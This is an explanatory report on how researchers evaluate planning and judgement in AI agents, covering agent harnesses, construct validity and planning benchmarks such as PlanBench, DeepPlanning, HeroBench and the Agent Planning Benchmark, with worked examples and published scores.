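# Measuring planning and deliberative judgement in autonomous AI systems

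## What is being measured when an AI agent plans and decides

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to what they return. Companies now give agents work that lasts for hours, such as repairing software or running experiments. The agent has to choose and order its steps and decide, with nobody watching each move, what to look at first, when a line of enquiry has failed and when to ask the person who set the task. Researchers try to measure these abilities separately from the other causes of a run's success or failure. Some write programs that check a plan against rules, some run long simulations, some test one decision at a time, and some ask human experts or other AI models to grade the agent.

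In this report, planning means choosing and ordering steps towards a goal under constraints, and revising them as new information arrives. Deliberative judgement means weighing options when no rule settles the choice, including the choice of whether to continue, ask or stop.

### Agent, harness and trajectory

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To read a log file or restart a program it needs software around it, and engineers call that software the harness. According to de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, a system counts as an agent harness only if it has four elements at the time the agent is working:

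- a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result;
- tools for perceiving and changing something outside the model;
- management of the context, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once;
- controls, such as limits and checks, that do not depend on the model's obedience.

Without the loop, the model answers once and stops. Without controls, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports having done.

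"Harness" also has an older meaning, the evaluation harness, the software that runs a set of tests and grades the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes the two and points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a model and an agent harness together. This matters particularly for measuring judgement, because if the harness drops an important log line from the context, the run may look exactly like one in which the model read the line and ignored it.

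The guide also defines terms for the test itself. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. Evaluators run several trials because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. The trajectory is the full record of a trial, consisting of the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may end its trajectory by saying that it has made the booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

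### One incident, taken apart

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far the company has automated its own work, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs (the long computations that produce AI models). An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. Because this is the company's account of its own product, it is weak evidence of how good the agent was. It is still a useful example, and this section adds a few invented details to make its parts easier to see.

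Suppose the upgrade changed forty settings and exactly one of them causes the crash. An agent that tests the settings one by one in random order will need about twenty tests on average. An agent that resets half of them, checks whether the jobs still crash, and keeps halving the suspect group will need at most six. Anyone can compare these two plans before the agent touches the cluster.

Carrying out a plan is separate from making it. The agent has to edit the right file, restart a job properly and read the log correctly. If it misspells the name of a setting, it will rule out that setting as the cause of a problem without ever having changed it, and even the best plan will then lead to a wrong answer.

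The agent must also make judgement calls that neither the plan nor its execution settles. Halving means changing twenty settings at once on live jobs, which may be riskier than changing one, and there is no rule for how much risk is worth taking to run six tests instead of twenty. If the logs also show memory errors on some machines, the agent must choose which cause to test first. If it starts with the memory and two checks find nothing, it must decide whether to drop that lead. At some point it might do better to ask the engineer, who may remember in a minute which flag a colleague added last week. In research, such decisions are part of what people in the field call research taste, which is judgement about which questions, experiments and results deserve effort. Anthropic also includes recognising that an approach is a dead end.

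Giving up on a lead involves both judging it worthless and ceasing to pursue it, and an agent may do the first without the second. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) recorded both in agents that search for information, and found that they recognised a failing source's results as useless but mostly kept querying it. Several of the models were small by current standards, so the finding may not apply to the strongest agents. It does show that asking a model what it thinks of a lead cannot replace observing what it does next.

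Finally, two agents with equal knowledge and equally good plans may still behave differently because one tends to ask early and the other to keep going. A stable tendency like this is a disposition. It differs from a skill because too much of it can hurt as well as too little, while more skill never makes success less likely. An agent that asks the engineer about each of the forty settings is useless, and one that never asks may restart jobs that belong to another team.

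### Why success alone does not separate them

Whether the jobs run again, the obvious score for the incident, depends on the agent's plan, execution, judgement calls and dispositions, and on luck. In the invented case, the agent that tests one setting at a time will find the right flag within five tests in one run out of eight, and in those runs it is at least as quick as the agent with the better plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, final success mixes the quality of the plan with tool use, the stability of the environment and the agent's recovery from errors. A failed run therefore gives a developer little idea of what to repair.

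Success can also be misleading. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), on agents that write software, notes that an agent may reach a correct result by a fragile or badly grounded route, and that a wrong result may still help show where the process broke down. For example, an agent might stop the crashes by switching off the whole upgrade without learning what was wrong with it. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) adds that two agents that solve the same task can differ greatly in retries, failed edits and requests for human help, and therefore in cost and risk.

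Anthropic's guide generally recommends grading what an agent produced rather than checking that it followed a particular sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. This is sound advice for a team that only wants to know whether its product works. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent decided well has to score something narrower or collect more than the final result.

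### Three things an evaluator can score

An evaluator can score the plan, a single decision, or the outcome of a long run. Each needs its own ground truth, the standard of correctness used to score it.

In a whole-plan test (some papers call this "holistic planning"), the model writes a complete plan before acting, and the evaluator scores that plan. The cleanest ground truth is a set of rules that a program can apply. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), which covers space missions, uses an external verifier to check first whether the agent's schedule satisfies the constraints and then how much of the mission's value it recovers. Most work has no such rules. For example, nobody has a complete model of a cluster in which jobs are crashing, so a person or a model has to read and judge a plan for finding the fault. Sun and colleagues use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's work, and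 give it a reference trajectory for comparison. A plan can differ from the reference without being wrong, provided that it is feasible and meets the constraints.

The next-step test measures a single decision by giving the model a partly finished run and having it choose what to do next. The ground truth is the best choice given what the agent could have known at that moment, which can be calculated if the probabilities and the value of each outcome are known. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a flag causes the crash and a 30% chance that faulty memory does. Finding and fixing a flag takes an hour, while finding and fixing a memory fault takes ten minutes. Starting with the flags takes 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 63 minutes on average, and starting with the memory takes 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 52 minutes, so the agent should check the memory first even though it is the less likely cause. Regret is the expected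 value of the best available option minus that of the chosen option, so an agent that starts with the flags has a regret of 11 minutes.

In a real incident, nobody knows that the figure is 70%, so evaluators rely on expert opinion or on how the run turned out. The outcome can be misleading. If the cause was a flag, the agent that checked the memory first lost ten minutes, but its decision was still good. Under the scoring rule in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026), hidden facts and later events cannot make a justified earlier decision inadequate.

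The ground truth for the outcome of a long run is a check on the final state of the environment, in this case that the jobs run and that putting the flag back makes them crash again. This check relies less on the evaluator's theory of good decisions and more on the environment, which has to be realistic and start clean for every trial. Evaluators often summarize such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Even this standard may be faulty. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Whether that was a success depends on the question being asked. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists three questions that a single verdict of "success" combines: whether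 the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to commit to the action.

### Does a test of "judgement" measure judgement?

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its name claims. The term comes from work on qualities such as personality, which cannot be measured directly as height can. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models. They treat each benchmark as a chain in which a phenomenon, such as mathematical reasoning, becomes a task, the task gets a metric, and the metric supports a claim about the phenomenon. Of the benchmarks that defined their phenomenon, nearly half used a contested definition.

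"Judgement" is at least as hard to define as "reasoning". A test might show a model a half-finished search for the crashing flag, ask for the next step, count how often the answer matches an expert's, and report the result as the model's judgement. This test looks right, which psychologists call face validity, the easiest kind of validity to get. But it has poor content validity, because it covers the choice of the next test and leaves out decisions to give up or ask for help. It may also measure memory, since a model that remembers the flag from a public bug report will score well without weighing any options. For such cases, Bean and colleagues recommend testing the background knowledge separately and adjusting the score. They also recommend measuring each component of a phenomenon on its own when there are several.

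Statistical evidence can help show whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) returns to the two criteria at the core of the original idea of construct validity. Tests of the same thing should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). If scores on a judgement test rise and fall exactly with scores on a test of coding knowledge, there is little reason to call it a test of judgement. A judgement test should also have predictive validity, meaning that agents that score well on single decisions should do better in long runs where decisions matter.

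Agreement among graders establishes only that a test is reliable, and a reliable test can consistently measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of graders who all score conversations with a badly simulated customer. They may agree perfectly, but the conversations they are scoring are distorted. Similarly, in the crashing-jobs case, three engineers who habitually blame the latest upgrade would agree on the next step, and they would mark down an agent that correctly checked the memory first.

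The choice of cases matters as much as the graders. If asking the engineer is correct in every scenario, an agent that always asks gets full marks. Anthropic had the same problem when evaluating web search, and eventually tested both queries that needed a search and queries that did not.

### Wisdom as the management of one's own reasoning

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) offers one account of what judgement consists of, starting from human wisdom. On this account, people need wisdom when analysis cannot solve a problem because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can assign probabilities, the situation lies far outside experience, or the calculation would take too long. People handle such problems with two layers of strategy. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, causal stories and formal methods, propose something to do.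 Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones through metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

Managing strategies consists of three processes, all of which occur in the example of the crashing jobs. Input-seeking means checking whether a strategy has the information it needs. Before halving the list of settings, the agent has to find out whether the list is complete. Conflict resolution means choosing when strategies disagree, as "suspect the most recent change" and "do the cheapest check first" do here. Outcome monitoring means noticing that a strategy has stopped working. Halving assumes that a single setting causes the crashes. If the jobs still crash after the agent resets one half of the settings, and crash again after it restores those and resets the other half, the assumption is false and the agent should drop the method, because continuing would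 show poor judgement even though it would follow the plan.

The account fits some of the decisions better than others. Johnson and colleagues are mostly concerned with what they call perspectival metacognition, which coordinates the interests and viewpoints of several people. They distinguish it from the simpler metacognition of checking one's reasoning on problems with a clear right answer. Finding the flag largely requires the simpler kind, while deciding whether to halt another team's jobs to find it sooner is much closer to what they mean by wisdom.

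In Johnson and colleagues' theory, wisdom depends on context and lies in how an agent selects its strategies. A test of wisdom therefore needs scenarios detailed enough to match the rich context of real situations, and graders must judge the process that led to a choice as well as the result. Existing tests of machine metacognition mostly measure whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are far more tractable but consider them too narrow. They suggest adapting tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. The model would reflect on what to do in a dilemma, and human raters would score the reflection on criteria fixed in advance. Other models could do the rating if their scores converge with one another's or with people's.

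Judging the process is the hardest demand to meet because, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, a model may make up its account of its reasoning afterwards. One way around this is to score observable behaviour. *GroundEval* (2026) does this by checking the traces an agent leaves and ignoring its private reasoning. In the example, that would mean checking which logs the agent opened before it blamed the upgrade. Such traces can show that the agent consulted the evidence, but not that it gave the evidence any weight.

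Piran instead changes the facts and checks whether the decision changes with them. Before any model runs, a panel writes down which actions are defensible at each stage and which new facts are material, meaning they warrant reconsidering some part of the decision. For example, a log showing crashes in jobs that never received the upgrade would be material, but an engineer repeating more insistently that the upgrade must be the cause would not. A model earns credit for revising its decision in response to material facts and for holding firm otherwise, but not for sticking consistently to a bad answer. The scenarios ask only for recommendations, which nobody carries out, so they test judgement separately from execution. The test is still a design that Piran has not validated, and Piran regards it as an open question whether its scores would predict good decisions any better than an ordinary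 measure of capability does.

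## Plans that a program can check

When people can write down every rule of a problem, a program can check whether a plan works without a grader's judgement. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, have compared their methods this way at international competitions since 1998.

### States, actions and a validator

The basic task is the classical planning problem, which *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) defines by a domain, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. The domain lists the possible actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take the action) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false). The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. The agent knows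 the full state, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Many of PlanBench's problems come from Blocksworld, a toy domain in which one hand moves blocks. In one problem, a red block starts on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. The hand must be empty to pick up a block from the table, and the block must have nothing on top of it.

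Suppose a model generates a plan to lift yellow off orange, pick up orange and stack orange on red. A validator, such as the widely used VAL, runs the plan from the initial state. The first step is legal and leaves the hand holding yellow. The second is illegal because the hand is not empty, so the validator rejects the plan and reports the step and the unmet precondition. If the model adds "put down yellow" after the first step, the four-step plan is valid.

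GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved this problem in six steps instead of four because it moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. Its plan is still valid. The cost ratio is the plan's cost divided by the lowest cost of any valid plan. If every step has the same cost, GPT-4's ratio is 6/4 = 1.5, and a perfect plan scores 1.

To compute the ratio, an evaluator has to know the lowest possible cost, which is much harder to find than checking one plan. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on a route-planning system, used a brute-force solver to find proven optima. In its route-planning tasks, the system's correct routes came within 2.21% of those optima on average. Testing only for validity would have missed most of the difference between CRAFT and a rival system, LLMAP, on a separate set of 1,000 queries. LLMAP answered about three quarters of them correctly, and CRAFT answered at least as many.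 But LLMAP stops at the first feasible route, and it had the best route, or tied for it, on at most 279 queries, compared with at least 695 for CRAFT.

### Early failures and current scores

In 2023, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 206 of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems (34.3%), while its predecessor InstructGPT did so for 41. When asked whether a given plan would work and, if not, why, GPT-4 answered correctly only 58.6% of the time. PlanBench also includes versions of its problems in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of blocks and actions. Renaming does not affect a conventional planner, so a model that does worse on these versions must have been relying on what the words mean. Such results supported the view that language models imitate plans they have read and cannot work out new ones.

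Two benchmarks from 2024 use everyday tasks instead of blocks. In TravelPlanner, an agent consults six databases and writes a multi-day itinerary. An agent built on GPT-4-Turbo passed every check on only 0.6% of the tasks. Google's Natural Plan has models schedule meetings, plan a day of visits to friends and arrange trips between cities linked by direct flights.

The 2023 finding no longer holds for the strongest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and checked every answer with VAL. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while the new Blocksworld problems have up to 477, and some plans for the new problems have more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1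 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best of three conventional planners solved 234.

When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, while GPT-5 fell to 152. Memory may explain part of Gemini's result, since its reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. But in the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and they consider conventional planners still far better at finding the shortest one. Those planners also solve many of the problems in seconds on a single processor.

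Recent scores on the older benchmarks are harder to interpret. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on samples from PlanBench and Natural Plan. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% or more on all four PlanBench tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49%. On Natural Plan's trip-planning task, Gemini scored 98.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 5.3%. A judge model graded the answers, and its success rates for the same set of answers varied by up to 12 points, far too little to explain these gaps. The older GPT-5 solved many larger problems when its plans were checked with VAL, so GPT-5.4's PlanBench scores may reflect the test conditions more than an inability to plan.

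*TriFlow* (2025) reports that 91.1% of plans for 180 TravelPlanner tasks passed every check. It used GPT-4o, already an old model by then, in a harness that retrieves facts, drafts a plan and revises it up to eight times. Much of the rise from 0.6% therefore probably came from the harness rather than the model.

### DeepPlanning: finding the facts first

In a classical planning problem, the model receives all the facts. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exact checking but makes the agent find the facts itself. The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. Every task has its own offline database, which the agent can reach only through tools. The travel databases average about 7,700 records each.

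The result of a travel task is a minute-by-minute schedule with an itemized budget. In a sample plan for three people going from Hefei to Nanjing, the train arrives at 07:14, they have half an hour to leave the station, and a 12-minute drive to the hotel costs 31 yuan. The next morning they wait 23 minutes for a museum to open. The two days cost 2,923 yuan.

Much of the information the agent needs is missing from the request. For each journey within a city, it has to look up the coordinates of both places and query the route between them. A shopper may not mention a clothing size or delivery address, which the agent must fetch from the shopper's profile. The agent discovers other facts only if it checks for them, such as that an attraction is closed on the chosen day or that a flight has only two seats left for a party of four.

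Local constraints apply to a single choice, such as a requirement that the hotel have three stars and a washing machine. Global constraints apply to the whole plan. For example, activities must not overlap, each journey must start where the last activity ended, and the total must stay within the budget. In shopping, coupons create global constraints. If a shopper needs a jacket and a 100-yuan pair of shoes, and a coupon takes 40 yuan off any cart over 300, a 190-yuan jacket brings the total to 290 yuan, while a 210-yuan jacket brings it down to 270 because the coupon applies (310 − 40).

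Zhang and colleagues build each task backwards, starting from a basic trip or set of products, then adding constraints and adjusting the database until exactly one best solution exists. A language model then turns the constraints into an ordinary request, which human experts check.

For travel tasks, code applies 21 checks grouped into eight dimensions, covering details such as opening hours and whether costs are added correctly. The first score gives one eighth of a point for each dimension in which every check passes. The second score is 1 if the plan meets every personal request and 0 if it misses any. The composite score is the average of the two, but a task counts as fully correct only if both are perfect. An itinerary that meets every request but fails one dimension therefore has a composite score of 94% and does not count as fully correct. For shopping tasks, code compares the cart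 with the one correct cart.

| Model | Travel: composite score | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: correct products | Shopping: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 85.8% | 35.0% | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | 75.1% | 22.7% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning off | 63.1% | 6.7% | 82.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 5.9% | 80.6% | 51.7% |

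The models tested date from 2025, so the scores do not show what the newest ones can do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with internal reasoning consistently do better. Reasoning more than tripled Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct itineraries, but it made no real difference to the model's shopping results. GPT-5.2 led in travel partly because it checked more, making about 224 tool calls per task.

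The drop from 85.8% to 35.0% does not by itself show that global planning is the weak point, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a failure to combine correct actions into a coherent whole. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the eight dimensions on average and met all personal requests in 83.3% of tasks. If its errors were independent, it would get everything right in about 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 31% of tasks, slightly below its actual 35.0%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a plan fails for one isolated error just as it does for a flawed overall design.

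The error analysis is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues annotated 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping, and one run could contain several errors. Failures of global optimization were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. The agent also violated constraints that the user had not stated, 86 times in travel and 21 times in shopping, for example by booking four people onto a flight with two seats. It also skipped searches and sometimes miscopied facts it had already found, such as writing a price of 100 yuan as 150.

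*GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests models on planning trips for several people, found that the most common structural error in all four models it examined was leaving out journeys between places in a city. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the four, made 42,000 such errors in 1,950 attempts, or about 22 per attempt. At that rate, the model is probably in the habit of omitting journeys from the written plan rather than making 22 separate miscalculations, but a checker counts both in the same way.

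### HeroBench: all the facts in the prompt

A bad itinerary in DeepPlanning may come from poor planning or from a fact that the agent never looked up. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to look things up by describing an entire game world in the prompt. It is a whole-plan test because the model writes its complete plan as Python code before a simulator runs any of it.

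A typical task is to defeat a monster. The model has to choose equipment that will win the fight, work out which materials each item needs, and gather and craft everything in a workable order. Choosing the equipment takes arithmetic. A weapon with base attack *a* and damage bonus *b*% does *a*(1 + *b*/100) − *a*(*r*/100) damage per turn to a monster with resistance *r*%. With an attack of 20, a bonus of 10% and a resistance of 30%, the weapon does 22 − 6 = 16 damage per turn, so a monster with 100 health points is defeated on the seventh turn if the character survives that long.

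The easiest tasks need about 40 actions, and those at the hardest of the nine basic levels need about 660. Across the nine levels, xAI's Grok-4 succeeded in 91.7% of tasks, GPT-5 in 83.9% and GPT-4.1 in 31.7%. A tenth level requires the character to train its skills first and adds attractive items that the character cannot make. At this level, Grok-4 succeeded in 65% of tasks and GPT-5 in 20%, although GPT-5 earned a progress score of about 60 out of 100 for valid intermediate steps.

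Because the designers know which equipment suffices, their program can distinguish a bad choice of equipment from mistakes in the details, such as wrong quantities or coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 22.2% of all tasks only because it chose equipment badly and 1.1% only because it got details wrong. For GPT-5, the figures were 8.3% and 5.6%. Anokhin and colleagues conclude that finding a good strategy is harder for strong models than writing out its steps. The results support this clearly for Gemini 2.5 Pro but more weakly for GPT-5.

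### Where checking goes wrong

A program applies its answer key consistently even when the key is wrong. La Malfa and colleagues checked Natural Plan by hand because models did well on its calendar tasks and badly on its trip tasks. They found that the reference answers for trips count a day of travel as a day in both cities. Suppose a traveller has six days and wants to spend three in Rome and four in Paris. This works under Natural Plan's convention, but a model that counts the travel day once needs seven days and cannot find a valid plan, so the score measures whether the model guesses the convention. According to La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count travel days only in the city of departure, which lowers their scores. GPT-5.4's score of 5.3% may have the same cause.

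Some of Natural Plan's calendar problems also have several valid answers, but the answer key lists only one. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) found the same fault in the trip problems, where itineraries that satisfied every constraint scored zero because they visited the cities in a different order from the reference. It instead scored each itinerary by the share of constraints it satisfied. Comparing a plan with a single reference is reliable only if the reference is the only correct answer, which DeepPlanning is designed to ensure.

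Errors can also arise before the check begins, because people write itineraries in ordinary language and programs need structured data. TravelPlanner uses GPT-4-Turbo to convert the itineraries, and DeepPlanning uses Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, so a good plan can fail because the model converted it incorrectly. Requiring a strict format avoids the conversion but penalizes models that plan well but make formatting mistakes. In HeroBench, 40.6% of attempts by OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b failed because the output was invalid.

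Some goals are too vague to encode. DeepPlanning replaces "a varied trip" with a rule against repetitive restaurants, which penalises the right plan for a traveller who wants noodles every day. *TripScore* (2025) uses a judge model to score the more subjective qualities of a travel plan, which makes the grading partly a matter of opinion again.

### Why exact checking is still worth having

Despite these objections, exact checking is still the only scoring that needs no opinion once the rules are fixed. The designers' opinions go into the rules, where anyone can read and dispute them. Because Natural Plan's answers are explicit, La Malfa and colleagues could find the double-counted days, and the benchmark's maintainers could correct the answers and rescore every old plan. *TREK* (2026), another travel benchmark, takes this approach further. It uses no judge model, and people have verified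 that each reference plan earns the maximum score. It also includes requests that no plan can satisfy, and the agent has to identify whether the route, a place or the budget makes them impossible.

However, exact checking limits what a test can measure. DeepPlanning's instructions tell the agent that the user's request is complete and forbid questions, because a single correct answer exists only if the user's preferences are settled in advance. The benchmark can therefore measure planning in detail, but not the judgement of when to ask. For example, the sample trip to Nanjing begins with a train at 06:19, and the rules forbid the agent from first asking whether the party minds leaving so early.

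## Scoring a written plan apart from its execution

The Agent Planning Benchmark, which Sun and colleagues published in June 2026, covers tasks that lack a complete set of rules for a program to check, such as working out a restaurant bill from two photographs. A model writes a plan without running any tools, and a judge model decides whether the plan would have worked. A crashed website or a slow network therefore cannot cause a failure.

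### Whole plans and next steps

The benchmark has 4,209 cases in 22 domains. Some come from the records of a public agent platform and others from older benchmarks, whose requests often needed little planning. In one older task, the user has photographs of a table and a menu and wants to know how much to pay for the beer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this task harder by having the user also ask for a bill with service charge and tax, split among three people, along with any discount, the beer's country of origin and an itemized receipt. Claude also generated the extra tools and the results they would return. The task grew from 5 steps to 11, and the expanded tasks average 12.3 steps.

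In the whole-plan test (1,109 cases), the model receives the request and a description of each tool. It returns a short strategy and an ordered list of tool calls, with a reason for each. Because nothing has run yet, it can describe an input by where it will come from, such as "the beer price found in step 5". In the next-step test (900 cases), the model sees part of a run, including what the tools returned, and gives the next one to three actions with exact inputs.

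The judge model gives each answer two scores. Correctness is a yes or a no. The grade runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and reflects how serious the faults are. The judge also marks which of six errors an answer contains. In the restaurant task, they might look like this:

- misunderstanding the goal: the plan recommends a beer instead of pricing the ones on the table;
- incompleteness: the plan never produces the receipt (in the next-step test, the equivalent error is concluding too early);
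- violating a constraint: the plan splits the bill between two people;
- faulty logic: the plan splits the bill before adding the tax;
- misusing a tool: the plan sends a photograph to a tool that accepts only text;
- hallucination: the plan calls a tool that does not exist.

Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, none newer than 2025. The table shows five of them.

| Model (year) | Whole plans correct | Whole-plan grade | Next steps correct |
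|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 74.5% | 0.91 | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 71.3% | 0.89 | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 64.1% | 0.86 | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 21.8% | 0.64 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 19.5% | 0.62 | 57.6% |

If every correct plan by GPT-5 earned a grade of 1, its incorrect plans averaged about 0.65. On the judge's scale, that roughly means a plan was on the right track but got one key component wrong.

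All 12 models did worse on whole plans than on next steps, and Sun and colleagues conclude that a complete plan takes more than locally reasonable decisions. That may be true, but the two percentages are not on the same scale. If GPT-5 had a 77.4% chance of getting each step of a 12-step plan right, and its errors were independent, it would write a correct plan less than 5% of the time. It did so 74.5% of the time, so the next-step test must be much stricter about each step. It requires exact inputs, some cases need three correct actions in a row, and the judge is told to count even a potential error as an error. The gap also appeared when both tests used the same 300 underlying tasks, but that does not make the marking equally strict.

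Comparisons between models within one test are safer. GPT-4o is about 20 points behind GPT-5 on next steps and 55 points behind on whole plans, as one would expect if small weaknesses accumulate over a long plan. GPT-5 violated a constraint in 16.4% of its whole plans and made a logic error in 6.3%. On next steps, it violated a constraint in 5.9% of answers and made a logic error in 16.3%. GPT-5 seems more likely to lose track of the user's requirements than to put steps in an impossible order when it writes the whole plan at once.

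### Irrelevant tools and broken tools

Real agents often have access to many more tools than a task needs. To imitate this, Sun and colleagues took 150 whole-plan cases and 150 next-step cases and made five versions of each, adding 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 irrelevant tools, for a total of 1,500 cases. The added tools are related to the subject of the request but cannot help with it. For example, when the request is for a detailed analysis of a stock, they include a tool that fetches the company's logo and another that fetches its executives' biographies.

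On the whole-plan cases, GPT-5 fell from 77.3% correct to 55.4%, a drop of 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 7.3. On the next-step cases, GPT-5 lost only 6.7 points. Its drop was larger on whole plans partly because a model writing a plan with a dozen tool calls has a dozen chances to choose a wrong tool.

The size of GPT-5's drop also depends on a marking rule that counts any use of an irrelevant tool as a tool error. Under this rule, an otherwise complete stock analysis fails if it also fetches the company's logo. GPT-5 used irrelevant tools 115 times in its whole plans, more than any other model, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 46 times. An unnecessary call takes extra time and money, and in some settings it carries risk, but the user may still get what they asked for. The 22-point drop therefore includes both wasteful plans and plans that would have failed.

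In the 300 broken-tool cases, the agent has just received an error showing that a tool it needs no longer works, and a substitute with a different name is available. One agent planning a romantic dinner cannot get air-quality data from its usual source and has to notice that another tool provides "atmospheric pollution" data. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 76.3%. GPT-4o switched in only 42.3%, but in another 46.3% it took some other reasonable action, which the judge is instructed to count as correct. Sun and colleagues describe GPT-4o's lower switching rate as a struggle with uncertainty, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a clearer weakness by calling the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases.

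### Tasks that cannot be done

The last 400 cases come closest to testing deliberative judgement, because the right response is to decline. Sun and colleagues took 100 solvable tasks and wrote four impossible versions of each. The first adds a requirement that nobody can meet, such as verification by a service that is down. The second depends on unavailable information, such as a phrase the user mentioned in a phone call. The third lacks an essential tool, and the fourth lacks the image that the request refers to. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model declined.

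| Model | Contradictory requirement | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |

Most models noticed explicit contradictions but did much worse when something the task needed was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 16% of the tasks with a missing tool and planned the rest as if they were feasible. No model did well on every type of infeasible task, so a single refusal rate would hide large differences between types.

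Some of the tasks labelled impossible are not clearly so. A capable model can count the objects in a photograph without a counting tool, so the missing-tool cases also forbid it from working without one, for example by estimating visually. Claude's 16% may partly measure how closely it follows that prohibition. In a sample case, the user wants to find a pizza restaurant on a map website and the agent has no tool for clicking. It can still move the pointer, drag, type and press keys, and a person could operate much of such a site from the keyboard.

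The format also matters. A plan that begins with "examine the image" is reasonable if the model expects to receive an image, and in a live run the agent would discover at the first step that it was missing. The standard whole-plan instructions also tell the model to assume that the request is solvable. If that line remained in these cases, a model had to contradict its instructions to decline. When a user refers to a phone call, the most helpful response is usually to ask what they said, which is different from both refusing and guessing.

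### Does a better plan produce a better run?

A plan score is of little use if agents with better plans do no better. Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans help on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent talks to a user and changes stored data, and 200 from τ²-bench, in which both the agent and a simulated user can act. Three models did each task without a plan, with a plan they had written, and with that same plan after they had revised it in response to one round of criticism. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the criticism, which consisted of a grade, the types of error and an explanation.

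| Test and model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5%, 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5%, 88.0% |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5%, 92.0% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0%, 65.5% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5%, 62.5% |
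| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0%, 83.5% |

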